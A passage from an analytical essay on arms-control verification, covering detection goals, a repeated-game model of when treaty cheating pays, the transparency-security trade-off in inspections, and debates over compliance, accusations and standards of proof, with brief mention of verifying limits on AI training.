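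The goals are less cautious than Nitze's test in another respect. The agency's glossary defines detection time as the time available before the state reaches the end of its path to the material. If inspectors used all of it, governments would have no time to decide and respond. With metal, even instant detection would give the Board of Governors and the Security Council only about a week. For the most sensitive materials, the goals may therefore guarantee detection but not an effective response, unless the state needs much longer to move the material and assemble the weapon, steps the estimates leave out.

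In the early 2000s the IAEA began to plan its work state by state. These plans can require a given probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of nuclear material within a set period. The agency also looks for undeclared material, but it has no inventory to check that material against.

### Deterrence by risk

Inspections can deter a state from cheating even if they are not certain to catch it. Nitze argued that the ability to detect and respond to violations would deter them, and the IAEA aims to deter diversion "through the risk of early detection". The agency calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", but the risk of detection accumulates in a simple way.

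If a covert programme has a 15% chance of being detected each year, its chance of being detected within five years is about 56% (1 − 0.85⁵), and within ten years about 80%. A state that needs a decade to build a useful force would therefore probably be caught, even with mediocre monitoring.

New START used the same principle on a small scale. At a missile base, Russia had to declare the number of warheads on every deployed missile, and US inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this at most ten times a year. If one missile in ten had carried more warheads than Russia declared, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one. The State Department credits the checks with discouraging false declarations.

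The arithmetic holds only if the chance of detection stays the same each year, however long a programme has remained hidden, which may be too optimistic. Suppose instead that half of all covert programmes are careless and have a 30% chance of detection each year, while the other half are so well hidden that nobody will ever find them. The average chance of detection is still 15% in the first year, but it reaches only 42% over five years and never exceeds 50%. A programme that has survived for years is probably one of the well-hidden ones. If a government knows that its own programme is well hidden, the average risk will not deter it.

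### When cheating stops paying

Whether a given risk of detection deters a state depends on what the state would gain by cheating and lose if caught. Analysts can compare the two using the theory of repeated games, which studies players who face each other many times.

In a simple model, two states have an arms-control agreement. Each year, each state receives *R* points if both comply and *P* if both arm. A state that cheats secretly while the other complies receives *T*. States care somewhat less about the future than the present, so a point next year is worth *D* points today. At the end of each year, an alarm occurs with probability *d* if a state cheated and *f* if both complied. An alarm ends the agreement, and both states arm in every later year.

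Suppose *T* is 5, *R* is 3, *P* is 1 and *D* is 0.9. In the earlier stag-hunt example, arming against a restrained rival was worth 2, less than shared restraint, so only fear could lead a government to arm. Here unseen cheating is worth 5, more than shared restraint, so a government is tempted to cheat even if it doesn't fear its rival. These are the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma, which critics of arms control attribute to Moscow and Beijing. If an agreement can hold between states with these preferences, it does not depend on their good intentions.

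To find out when it holds, let *G* be the value to a state of having a live agreement instead of a dead one, counting all future years. This year the live agreement is worth *R* − *P* more. It survives into next year with probability 1 − *f*, and is then worth *G* again. So

*G* = (*R* − *P*) + *D*(1 − *f*)*G*, which gives *G* = (*R* − *P*) / (1 − *D*(1 − *f*)).

Cheating for one year gains *T* − *R* immediately. It also raises the probability of an alarm from *f* to *d*, and an alarm costs the state *G* from next year, which is *DG* at today's value. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if

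*T* − *R* ≤ *D*(*d* − *f*)(*R* − *P*) / (1 − *D*(1 − *f*)).

If cheating for one year does not benefit a state, cheating for longer does not either, because the state faces the same choice each year. The left side of the condition is 2 in this example. The right side is the largest gain from cheating that the agreement can withstand, which depends heavily on the quality of the alarms.

| Yearly chance of an alarm if a state cheats | Yearly chance of an alarm if both comply | Largest gain from cheating the agreement can withstand | Does restraint hold? |
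|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5.6 | Yes |
| 50% | 25% | 1.4 | No |
| 70% | 25% | 2.5 | Yes |
| 15% | 0% | 2.7 | Yes |
| 15% | 5% | 1.2 | No |

False alarms weaken restraint in two ways. They reduce how much cheating raises the risk of an alarm, and they shorten the life of the agreement, so the state has less to lose by cheating. The second effect explains why the agreement in the third row can withstand less than half as much temptation as the one in the first, even though both rows have a gap of 45 percentage points between the two alarm rates. A more sensitive sensor can therefore weaken an agreement if it adds as many false alarms as true ones. In this example, a 15% yearly chance of detection is enough only if false alarms occur in fewer than about 2% of years.

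Impatience can also make restraint fail. With alarm rates of 50% and 5%, this happens if *D* is below about 0.71. A leader who expects war or a loss of power soon may be that impatient.

The condition explains why a state would choose not to cheat. It leaves out the harm to the victim if the state cheated anyway, so the timing test is still necessary.

An agreement may end even if both states comply with it. If there is a 5% chance each year of a false alarm that ends the agreement, it has a 40% chance of ending within ten years. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) applies the same logic to secret price-fixing. In its model, firms agree to restrict output, but each sees only the market price and not what the others produce, so a low price could mean that a firm overproduced or that customers bought less. The firms therefore agree to return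 to ordinary competition for a fixed time whenever the price falls below a set level. No firm in the model ever cheats, but price wars still break out when demand is low.

The firms fight the price war even though they know that weak demand caused the low price. If they overlooked low prices, any firm could overproduce without risk, and the arrangement would collapse. Similarly, two states might have to carry out their threat after an alarm that both believe to be false.

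In Green and Porter's model, firms resume cooperating after a price war, and two states could likewise resume an agreement after suspending it. If alarms occurred in 50% of years with cheating and 5% of years without it, suspending the agreement for four years after each alarm would be enough to deter cheating, but three years would be slightly too short. If false alarms occurred in 25% of years, no suspension would be long enough. Suspension is also harder for states than for firms, because a firm can cut its output again the next day, but weapons built during a suspension still exist when it ends.

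Governments have more sensible options than ending an agreement at the first alarm. In 1987 President Reagan charged the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation of a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on testing, says that US agencies had split three to three and that the estimate behind the charge did not properly account for geological differences between the two countries' test sites. The United States withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site in 1988. Schelling and Halperin recommended a similar approach. According to Gallagher, they saw a compliance dispute as further negotiation over what the rules meant, whether a state was following them and how to put things right. Checking an alarm in this way reduces false alarms, but it may take longer than the timing test allows.

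### Objections to the standard

The standard depends on a judgement of what is militarily significant, and governments and their critics often disagree about this. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argues that Soviet violations were often militarily significant. Its most serious examples are missile-tracking radar and the SS-25, a missile that it says violated the 1979 SALT II agreement. Hafemeister considers the radar at Krasnoyarsk a clear violation but says it could not have helped much in shooting down American missiles.

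In 1992 the Senate required the president to compare the military significance of Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance. The report had 11 pages on violations, about two on compliance and little more than one on the balance between them, and the executive branch removed the words "Military Significance" from the title. Hafemeister, who had helped to frame the requirement as a Senate staff member, was understandably irritated. He points out that the Senate committee had already used a model of a nuclear exchange to estimate how many weapons would survive with and without violations. Analysts can therefore measure military significance, at least for large nuclear arsenals, if officials want them to.

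Often the dispute is about how much risk to accept, which no model can settle. In early 1963, Daley recalls, Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Neither number was based on seismology. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. The standard for adequate verification is also flexible, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, cautioned in the 1980s that worries about verification might be genuine or might be a convenient way to block limits that a government did not want.

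This view can also make a government look too relaxed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research institute, complained of "implausibly confident proclamations" about New START and said they delayed stronger action against Russia. The criticism has some force, because the State Department itself said that satellites and other national technical means could not replace the information that inspections and data exchanges had provided, and much of the department's evidence is in a classified annex.

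Small breaches may also add up. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) warned of "incremental violations" that could alter the military balance. Forty extra warheads would make little difference to a force of 1,550, but forty more every year would add 400 in a decade. Secretary of State James Baker accepted part of this argument in 1992, when he repeated Nitze's definition to the Senate and added that verification should also detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. This made the standard stricter than Nitze's, because a government can see a pattern only if it detects some of the small breaches that form it. But a state that repeats a violation gives monitors another chance to catch it each time.

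The smaller INF breaches did not accumulate in this way. For instance, the Soviet Union moved missiles on their launchers in ways the treaty did not allow, but it notified the United States of nearly 200 such journeys itself. It changed its practice after talks in the treaty's compliance commission. Hafemeister attributes most of these breaches to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. That seems right, since a state seeking a hidden advantage would hardly have announced the journeys.

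The most damaging objection is that detection achieves little if the cheater does not expect a response. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* argued that since 1961 Washington had failed to react effectively to Soviet violations, so Moscow had kept the gains and suffered no comparable loss. It called for penalties in the treaty. Whether governments usually respond is a historical question, but in the repeated game an agreement can survive considerable doubt about the response. With alarm rates of 50% and 5%, restraint holds as long as each state expects at least 28% of alarms to end the agreement.

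The threat to end the agreement must be credible, but it may be empty, because the wronged state would lose 2 points a year, as much as the cheater. If both would rather patch things up, the cheater can count on forgiveness. Smaller penalties, such as the extra inspections and suspended market access that Daley proposes for AI, are easier to believe because they do less harm to the state imposing them. They must still be large enough to deter cheating. In the example, a penalty that left the agreement in place would have to take about 5 points from the cheater, which is what the agreement is worth to it over two and a half years.

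## The view that inspection reveals too much

Penalties for cheating work only if someone detects it, and for many weapons that requires inspectors on site. Inspectors may also learn things unrelated to the agreement, such as where the air defences are weak or how few shells are in the depots. A state that has fully complied may therefore have good reason to keep them out.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) base a general theory of arms control on this problem. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could negotiate the same balance of power without the expense. The usual explanation for why they rarely do is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections. They argue that states often refuse because of the transparency-security trade-off, which for many weapons leaves no level of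 monitoring that is both sufficient to detect cheating and safe for the inspected state.

### How the model works

In the model, two states dispute something they can divide, such as territory or influence. State B can arm, and state A wants to prevent it. In each period, A either offers B a share or takes a costly action, such as an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept. If B rejects the offer, conflict follows. If B accepts, it decides whether to pay for a secret weapons effort, which may not succeed in that period. A may then detect the effort, and is more likely to if B has admitted monitors. But admitting monitors also improves A's prospects in a conflict and worsens B's.

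Under a deal, B does not arm and A gives it a larger share in return. Coe and Vaynman call the deal closed if A relies on its own intelligence, and open if B lets monitors in.

To state the condition for a closed deal, let *q* be the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and *m* the chance that A detects work that has not yet succeeded. Let *k* be the cost of the work, *N* the amount by which B would be better off armed than caught and punished, and *S* the total that the deal saves both sides. As before, a point in the next period is worth *D* points now. A closed deal is possible if

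*D*[*q* + *m*(1 − *q*)]*S* ≥ *DqN* − *k*.

The left side is the largest reward A can offer B for compliance, multiplied by the chance that B loses it by cheating. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating.

Suppose the stakes are worth 100 over all future periods. A conflict now would leave A with 52 and B with 40, and destroy the other 8. With the weapon, B could get 80. If *q* is 10%, *k* is 1.6 and *D* is 0.9, a closed deal needs at least a 20% chance of detection in each period. If the weapon could get B 95 instead, the deal would need a chance of at least about 41%.

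When A's own intelligence falls short of this, only an open deal can work. An open deal must meet a similar condition, but with the better odds of detection that inspectors provide. It must also give A at least what A could gain by attacking with the help of whatever the inspectors learned, and give B at least what B could gain by throwing the inspectors out and arming. In the example, B's minimum is about 42, which leaves at most 58 for A. If inspections raise the value of an attack from 52 to 56, a deal can still hold, provided that the inspectors detect enough. If they raise it to 60, the two sides' minimum demands add up to 102, so no deal is possible.

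The theory implies that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly A could respond. With perfect monitoring, A would see B start to arm and would be no worse off than without a deal. This result differs from Nitze's requirement that detection come in time for an effective response because Nitze compared a violation with compliance, while Coe and Vaynman compare it with having no agreement. Their result also assumes that A stays as ready to respond as it would be without a deal, but a government that disbands units because it trusts a treaty gives up some of that readiness.

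The model also leaves out an important kind of covert programme, one that stays secret even after it succeeds. In the model, A learns of B's success immediately, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. That fits a state that wants a bomb for leverage, but not the Soviet biological programme, which Moscow kept secret.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman first test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work before the war, so the United States did not trust its own intelligence and wanted highly intrusive inspections. Washington was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work,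 but he also lived in them. The security office in charge of concealing Iraq's weapons programmes also protected him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime, and nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to Saddam's security.

Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. It is plausible that Iraq would have accepted inspection, but doubtful that war would have been avoided, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam and might not have rewarded him for complying, as he had good reason to suspect.

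The interwar powers provide a better test because they agreed to limit some weapons and not others. They limited battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one "from one source or another". Armies and air forces were harder to count, since conscripts returned to civilian life and factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspection could have dealt with this. The Allies had supervised German disarmament closely after 1918, and even the French admitted that the supervision had worked.

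Britain refused to accept the same treatment. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". The Americans feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. The American worry fits the model well, but the British one fits only partly, because Britain wanted to hide its weakness from France as well as from possible enemies. It had promised under the Locarno treaty to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that French inspectors would discover that the promise was worthless.

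Coe and Vaynman compare Cold War negotiations that failed with similar ones that succeeded. A 1951 CIA estimate had noted that the freer the inspection, the harder Soviet concealment would be, "but the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and Coe and Vaynman cite records showing that American officials did not want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either. By the time of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) in 1972, satellites could count launchers, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. The satellites could not see the missiles themselves, so the agreement limited silos and submarines instead.

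The INF Treaty negotiations show how changing the inspection method can produce a deal. The early American proposal for inspections "anytime, anywhere" became known in Washington as "Fruit Loops", because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast-cereal factory. The final treaty let each side keep permanent monitors at one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the closed canister, enough to tell the two missiles apart without revealing the SS-25's design.

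Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what inspectors would find. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would discover how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, and "see all that shame". The politicians overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the resistance to inspection had mostly been meant to hide weaknesses and inadequacies. The trade-off that had blocked a treaty for years was therefore partly about sparing generals embarrassment.

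The three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off played some part in these arms races, but the figure does not measure how much of the spending it caused. The theory also does not easily explain the Biological Weapons Convention. It predicts an agreement without inspections only if governments can detect cheating well enough on their own, and nobody could do that for biological weapons in 1972. Coe and Vaynman could reply that a treaty the Soviet Union was breaking was never a deal in their sense, but then a signature alone would not be evidence for their theory.

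### Why the problem differs between technologies

The trade-off is much more severe for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Monitors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and they learn more about other things while looking when integration is high.

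| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft and artillery: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and space technology since 1970: no agreements |

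Missile silos are the easiest case. In 1962 American intelligence could locate Soviet space-launch sites but could not tell the space programme from the missile programme, because they shared boosters and launch facilities. By the early 1970s military missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known pads above ground. In a 1971 estimate, American analysts told them apart without difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change, as well as better satellites, made SALT I possible. Both happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

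Biotechnology is close to the opposite. The agents are microscopic, and Daley points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. The surrounding plant may be full of commercial secrets, and governments have secrets of their own. According to a history of the Soviet biological programme cited by Coe and Vaynman, the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, even after discovering the size of that programme, mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

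Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but nuclear technology has few uses and is usually kept separate from other facilities. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets from West German reactors. They mentioned no danger to German security beyond the nuclear programme, and West Germany accepted inspection.

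Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 military technologies, dividing some by period to make 29 cases. They rate 23 as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the theory predicts only "modest" prospects for technologies with one favourable feature and one unfavourable one, which fits both success and failure. Talks failed on early rockets and succeeded on nuclear technology, but Vaynman and Volpe place both in this category and rate both as strong support.

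Chemical and biological weapons pose a more specific problem for this view. Vaynman and Volpe give modern biotechnology and chemical technology the same scores: military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, armed forces use the technology little, and the economy uses it widely. Yet they put biotechnology in the category with the worst prospects for arms control and chemical technology in a better one. Only chemical weapons have an international inspectorate, and identical scores cannot explain that difference. Daley mentions disputes over export controls and biodefence as other reasons why talks on biological inspections failed.

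The best evidence for this view comes from space, where the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. In the 1960s, American intelligence could usually work out what a Soviet satellite was for, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that it was harmless. The two governments signed SALT II and the INF Treaty during the same years, so hostility alone cannot explain the failure.

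### Doubt as an opening for agreement

Neither theory does much to explain when states reach agreements. The missiles that the INF Treaty banned were as easy to hide in 1987 as in 1983. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), seeks an explanation in domestic politics. She counts about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when a change of leaders, a political scandal or public unrest makes other governments less sure what a state wants.

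She describes two ways this can happen. States that had expected each other to cooperate may hedge by putting an informal understanding into writing, usually with light reporting requirements. States that had expected each other to cheat may risk an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring. In September 1987 President Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal. The two sides still distrusted each other, but they were less certain of each other's hostility than before.

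This complicates the view that suspicion destroys restraint. A government that goes from 90% sure that its rival is cheating to 50% sure is more uncertain but also more hopeful. In the stag-hunt example, 50% would still be far too much doubt for it to hold back without monitoring. Vaynman's argument makes the trade-off more important, because the rivals who most need intrusive inspection are also most likely to misuse what it reveals. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, told colleagues in 1988 that they would have to balance the intrusiveness they demanded against its effect on their own security.

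### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks of 1963 show the trade-off. Governments could monitor tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space without entering each other's territory. But seismologists could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three visits a year, while the United States demanded seven.

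The difference between three and seven visits could have mattered. If 50 tremors a year remained unexplained and five of them were secret tests, inspectors who picked sites at random would have had a 28% chance of reaching at least one test with three visits and a 55% chance with seven. If only one of the 50 was a test, the chances would have been 6% and 14%. Seven visits would have deterred a series of tests much better than three, but even seven would have done little to deter a single test. Inspectors who could pick out the most suspicious tremors would have done better in both cases.

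Soviet negotiators had long argued that compulsory inspections would endanger state security by collecting information unrelated to testing. A secret paper prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, judged that Moscow's main concern was military, since access to Soviet territory might reveal targets and make an American strike on Soviet forces more effective. A secondary concern was that Soviet leaders did not want an outside authority operating on their soil.

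The treaty the two governments signed later that year matches the theory's prediction, since it left out underground tests, the ones that required visits. The gap between three and seven visits is harder to explain. Once Moscow had accepted three, four more might not have revealed much, though Moscow may have cared less about the number of visits than about where inspectors could go and what equipment they could bring. Daley notes that the governments also disagreed about inspection procedures.

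Domestic politics may account for part of the gap. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, and American opponents of a ban could cite this as proof that no ban was verifiable, however difficult it was in practice. During the Cold War the United States also sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, expecting Moscow to take the blame for refusing. The stated numbers may therefore not have been either side's real limit. The evidence that Moscow feared exposing its targets is also partly an American judgement of Soviet motives, and internal Soviet records from the period are scarce.

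### Loosening the trade-off

Better sensors can help by making inspectors unnecessary, as satellites did for silos. Another solution is managed access, which lets the inspected state shield unrelated secrets as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check. The INF scanner worked on this principle. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe similarly limited when and where inspectors could go. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran concentrated its monitoring on reactors and enrichment plants, where inspectors would learn little about Iran's other defences, rather than on military bases.

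A neutral inspectorate could in theory remove the problem by reporting only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to keep everything else secret, which became difficult after the CIA penetrated the inspections in Iraq. Daley, writing about possible limits on AI computing, argues that the software used to find violations can also extract secrets from data that seemed harmless when a state handed it over. A state may therefore refuse to share data because of what a rival could learn from it years later.

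### Honest secrecy and cheating

The trade-off also gives cheaters a respectable excuse. A government hiding a weapons plant and one protecting its air defences can both refuse inspection by citing the risk of spying, and other governments have to judge how strongly a refusal suggests cheating.

In the model, a rival learns very little from a refusal to admit inspectors. Without a deal, B keeps monitors out even though A already knows that B is arming, so the secrecy serves only to protect B in a conflict. Real governments are less certain, but a similar logic applies. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is cheating, and that a cheater would refuse an inspection 95% of the time. If an honest state would refuse 20% of the time, a refusal raises the suspected chance of cheating to 54%. If the site is so sensitive that an honest state would refuse 80% of the time, the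 figure rises only to 23%. American officials who saw Saddam's closed palaces as proof of a weapons programme reasoned as though an innocent ruler would have opened them.

Their mistake was understandable, because Iraq had obstructed inspectors both to hide weapons programmes and to protect the regime. For several years after the war it was hiding parts of those programmes, and much of the truth came out only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. The pattern of refusals did not show which reason applied, because the same office guarded both kinds of secret. Some American analysts suggested at the time that fear for the regime might be part of the explanation, but the best evidence for this came from recordings captured after the invasion.

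The Soviet Union agreed to inspections in Antarctica in 1959, which Coe and Vaynman take as a sign that it did not reject inspection on principle. But the agreement doesn't show whether it refused inspections elsewhere to protect military secrets or to hide violations, because it had few military secrets in Antarctica and probably no violations to hide there.

A more useful test is to offer the state a way to show that it is complying without revealing its secrets. A state worried only about espionage should be willing to negotiate over a scanner, a screen in front of unrelated equipment or a different team of inspectors, while a cheater has reason to reject any procedure that would expose the violation. If a state turns down several serious offers, there is much more reason to suspect it. The test is imperfect because a cheater can accept the procedure and move the work elsewhere, and an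 honest state may not trust a device its rival has built. After the INF Treaty took effect, the Soviets complained that the American scanner was collecting images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

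## The view that accusations do more harm than most violations

Moscow could treat the scanner's oversized images as a fault for technicians to correct, or as proof that Washington was using the treaty to spy. People who think accusations do more harm than most violations believe governments are too quick to assume bad faith in such cases. In their view, most breaches are small, accidental or open to argument, and a public charge of cheating makes a dispute harder to settle. The charge may also be mistaken, and the government that made it will find it hard to take back.

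### Breaches as problems to manage

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) make the best-known argument for handling breaches quietly. They argue that states seldom break treaties on purpose, but admit that nobody can prove this because nobody knows how to measure compliance. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, and it is unclear how to rate its compliance.

They still think it sensible to start by assuming that states usually comply. A government signs a treaty only after its ministries have bargained over the terms, so the terms probably suit it fairly well. Following an existing rule takes less effort than reconsidering it every year, and an official who wants to break the rule has to persuade colleagues who would rather keep it.

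Chayes and Chayes trace most apparent violations to vague treaty terms, states' limited capacity to comply, or delay. The 1972 treaty on missile defences, for example, required early-warning radars to stand "along the periphery" of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 km from the border, and it was debatable whether that counted as the periphery. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged Moscow to put the Krasnoyarsk radar 700 km from the border.

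The United States also took advantage of vague terms. SALT I prohibited deliberate concealment, but American crews put opaque shelters over missile silos while working on them. Under President Reagan, Pentagon lawyers checked each missile-defence test against their own detailed rules and concluded that it complied with the 1972 treaty. The rules were classified, and outsiders could not see some of the design limits that made a test lawful. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted the same assurance from Moscow.

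A state may also lack the means to do what it promised. After the Soviet Union broke up, some of its successors did not have the money or expertise to destroy the weapons they had inherited. Even the United States and West Germany, whose export-control agencies were among the most capable in the world, failed to stop their own companies from supplying Iraq's nuclear programme. Many treaties also give states years to comply, so an observer who checks halfway through may mistake a slow state for a dishonest one.

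Chayes and Chayes compare a treaty to a speed limit. Traffic on American highways averages perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit, and the police mostly tolerate this because the roads are still safe enough. Treaty members likewise need to keep violations at a level the agreement can survive. The acceptable level depends on the stakes, and one egregious breach by a major power might exceed it.

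They recommend persistent questioning, which they call "jawboning". Other members ask the suspected state to explain itself, clarify the rule if it is vague, and offer help if the state lacks capacity. An honest state can then correct the problem, while a cheater gradually runs out of excuses and must either comply or defy the treaty openly. Moscow claimed for years that the Krasnoyarsk radar tracked objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

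Krasnoyarsk is a difficult case for the view that accusations are harmful. Washington publicly accused Moscow in successive annual reports and made future arms agreements depend on a solution. Private persuasion alone might not have worked.

Chayes and Chayes also describe the radar as the only indisputable Soviet arms-control violation on Washington's annual lists. That was too generous by 1993, because President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged in 1992 that Moscow had continued its biological weapons programme in breach of the 1972 convention. The programme ran in secret for two decades, which vague treaty wording can't explain, though it may explain a radar in the wrong place.

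### Why good compliance may prove little

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agree that states mostly keep their treaties, but think this is largely because most treaties require little of them.

They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes and finds equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals waste money. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have chosen easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect everyone to break.

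Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth of cooperation" as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties create more temptation to cheat and therefore need stronger punishments. In their model, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% is stable if each violation brings two periods of punishment. A cut of more than about 37% is unstable even if the punishment lasts for ever.

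The early nuclear agreements were shallow by this measure. They required each side to do roughly what it had already planned, so complying with them did not show much restraint. SALT I froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II allowed each side's total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

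The INF Treaty and the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which cut the warheads it covered by 40%, required much more, though neither had formal penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was changing, so comparing the treaties with old Soviet plans overstates how much they required. This is more convincing for START than for the INF Treaty, which the Soviet Union signed in 1987, when it was intact and still a military rival.

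They find deliberate cheating on the ambitious naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in 1922. One historian they quote writes that the Japanese "broke the rules seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely". The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than Japan had announced. Some of their other examples are weaker. The battleship *Yamato* was not a violation, because Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over a 33,000-ton limit, but the United States relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 tons of extra protection, so this is the kind of dispute over wording that Chayes and Chayes describe.

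Both sides cite the reduction of oil discharges from tankers as a success that supports their view. From 1954, treaties limited how much oil tankers could discharge on a voyage, but many captains ignored the limits because nobody could watch them. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks on new tankers, and nearly all owners complied. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port officials could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that those officials could also detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost of about $20,000 a day. The rule probably needed both easy inspection and the threat of detention, because inspections without penalties would not have deterred shipowners, and officials could not have punished violations they couldn't detect.

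If Downs and colleagues are right, the management approach works best for treaties that require little of their members. When a treaty restricts a weapon that governments badly want, more of the breaches will be deliberate, and somebody will have to accuse the cheater before anyone can impose a penalty.

### How much proof is enough

A government makes a partly political choice when it decides how sure it should be before trusting a treaty or declaring that a rival has broken one. In *The politics of verification*, Gallagher (2003) follows the American debate over test bans from Eisenhower to Clinton. She finds that the dominant assumptions about verification in US policy shaped domestic debates in ways that hindered stable agreement on significant limits. In Daley's summary of her argument, scientists can measure what an instrument will miss, but politicians decide how much of the remaining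 risk to accept.

In the dispute over muffled nuclear tests, opponents of a ban assumed that a cheater could secretly dig the underground cavity needed and contain the explosion perfectly, while supporters emphasised how hard this would be. Both sides had real technical evidence, but they could not use it to decide which standard to adopt. Opponents had the easier task because they needed only one imaginable way to cheat, while supporters had to answer every suggestion. Daley expects the same tactic in any debate over limits on AI training, with opponents able to present each conceivable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

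The Stimson Center, an American research institute, says that judgements about whether a treaty is verifiable depend on assumptions about the other side's motives, the military value of cheating and the chances of an effective response. Two analysts with the same sensor data may therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a technical mistake.

A strict standard is not always a pretext. Christopher Ford, a former senior State Department official, argues in the exchange *Wellen and Ford* that American conservatives worry more about verification because they have less faith that a treaty's legal force will deter an adversary. That is a fair reason to demand strict verification, especially if a surprise would do great harm. Gallagher's argument is most useful against people who present such a demand as a scientific finding.

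### Four disputed accusations

Four American accusations show how such judgements can go wrong. They are famous because they were doubtful, so they cannot be used to estimate how often accusations are mistaken.

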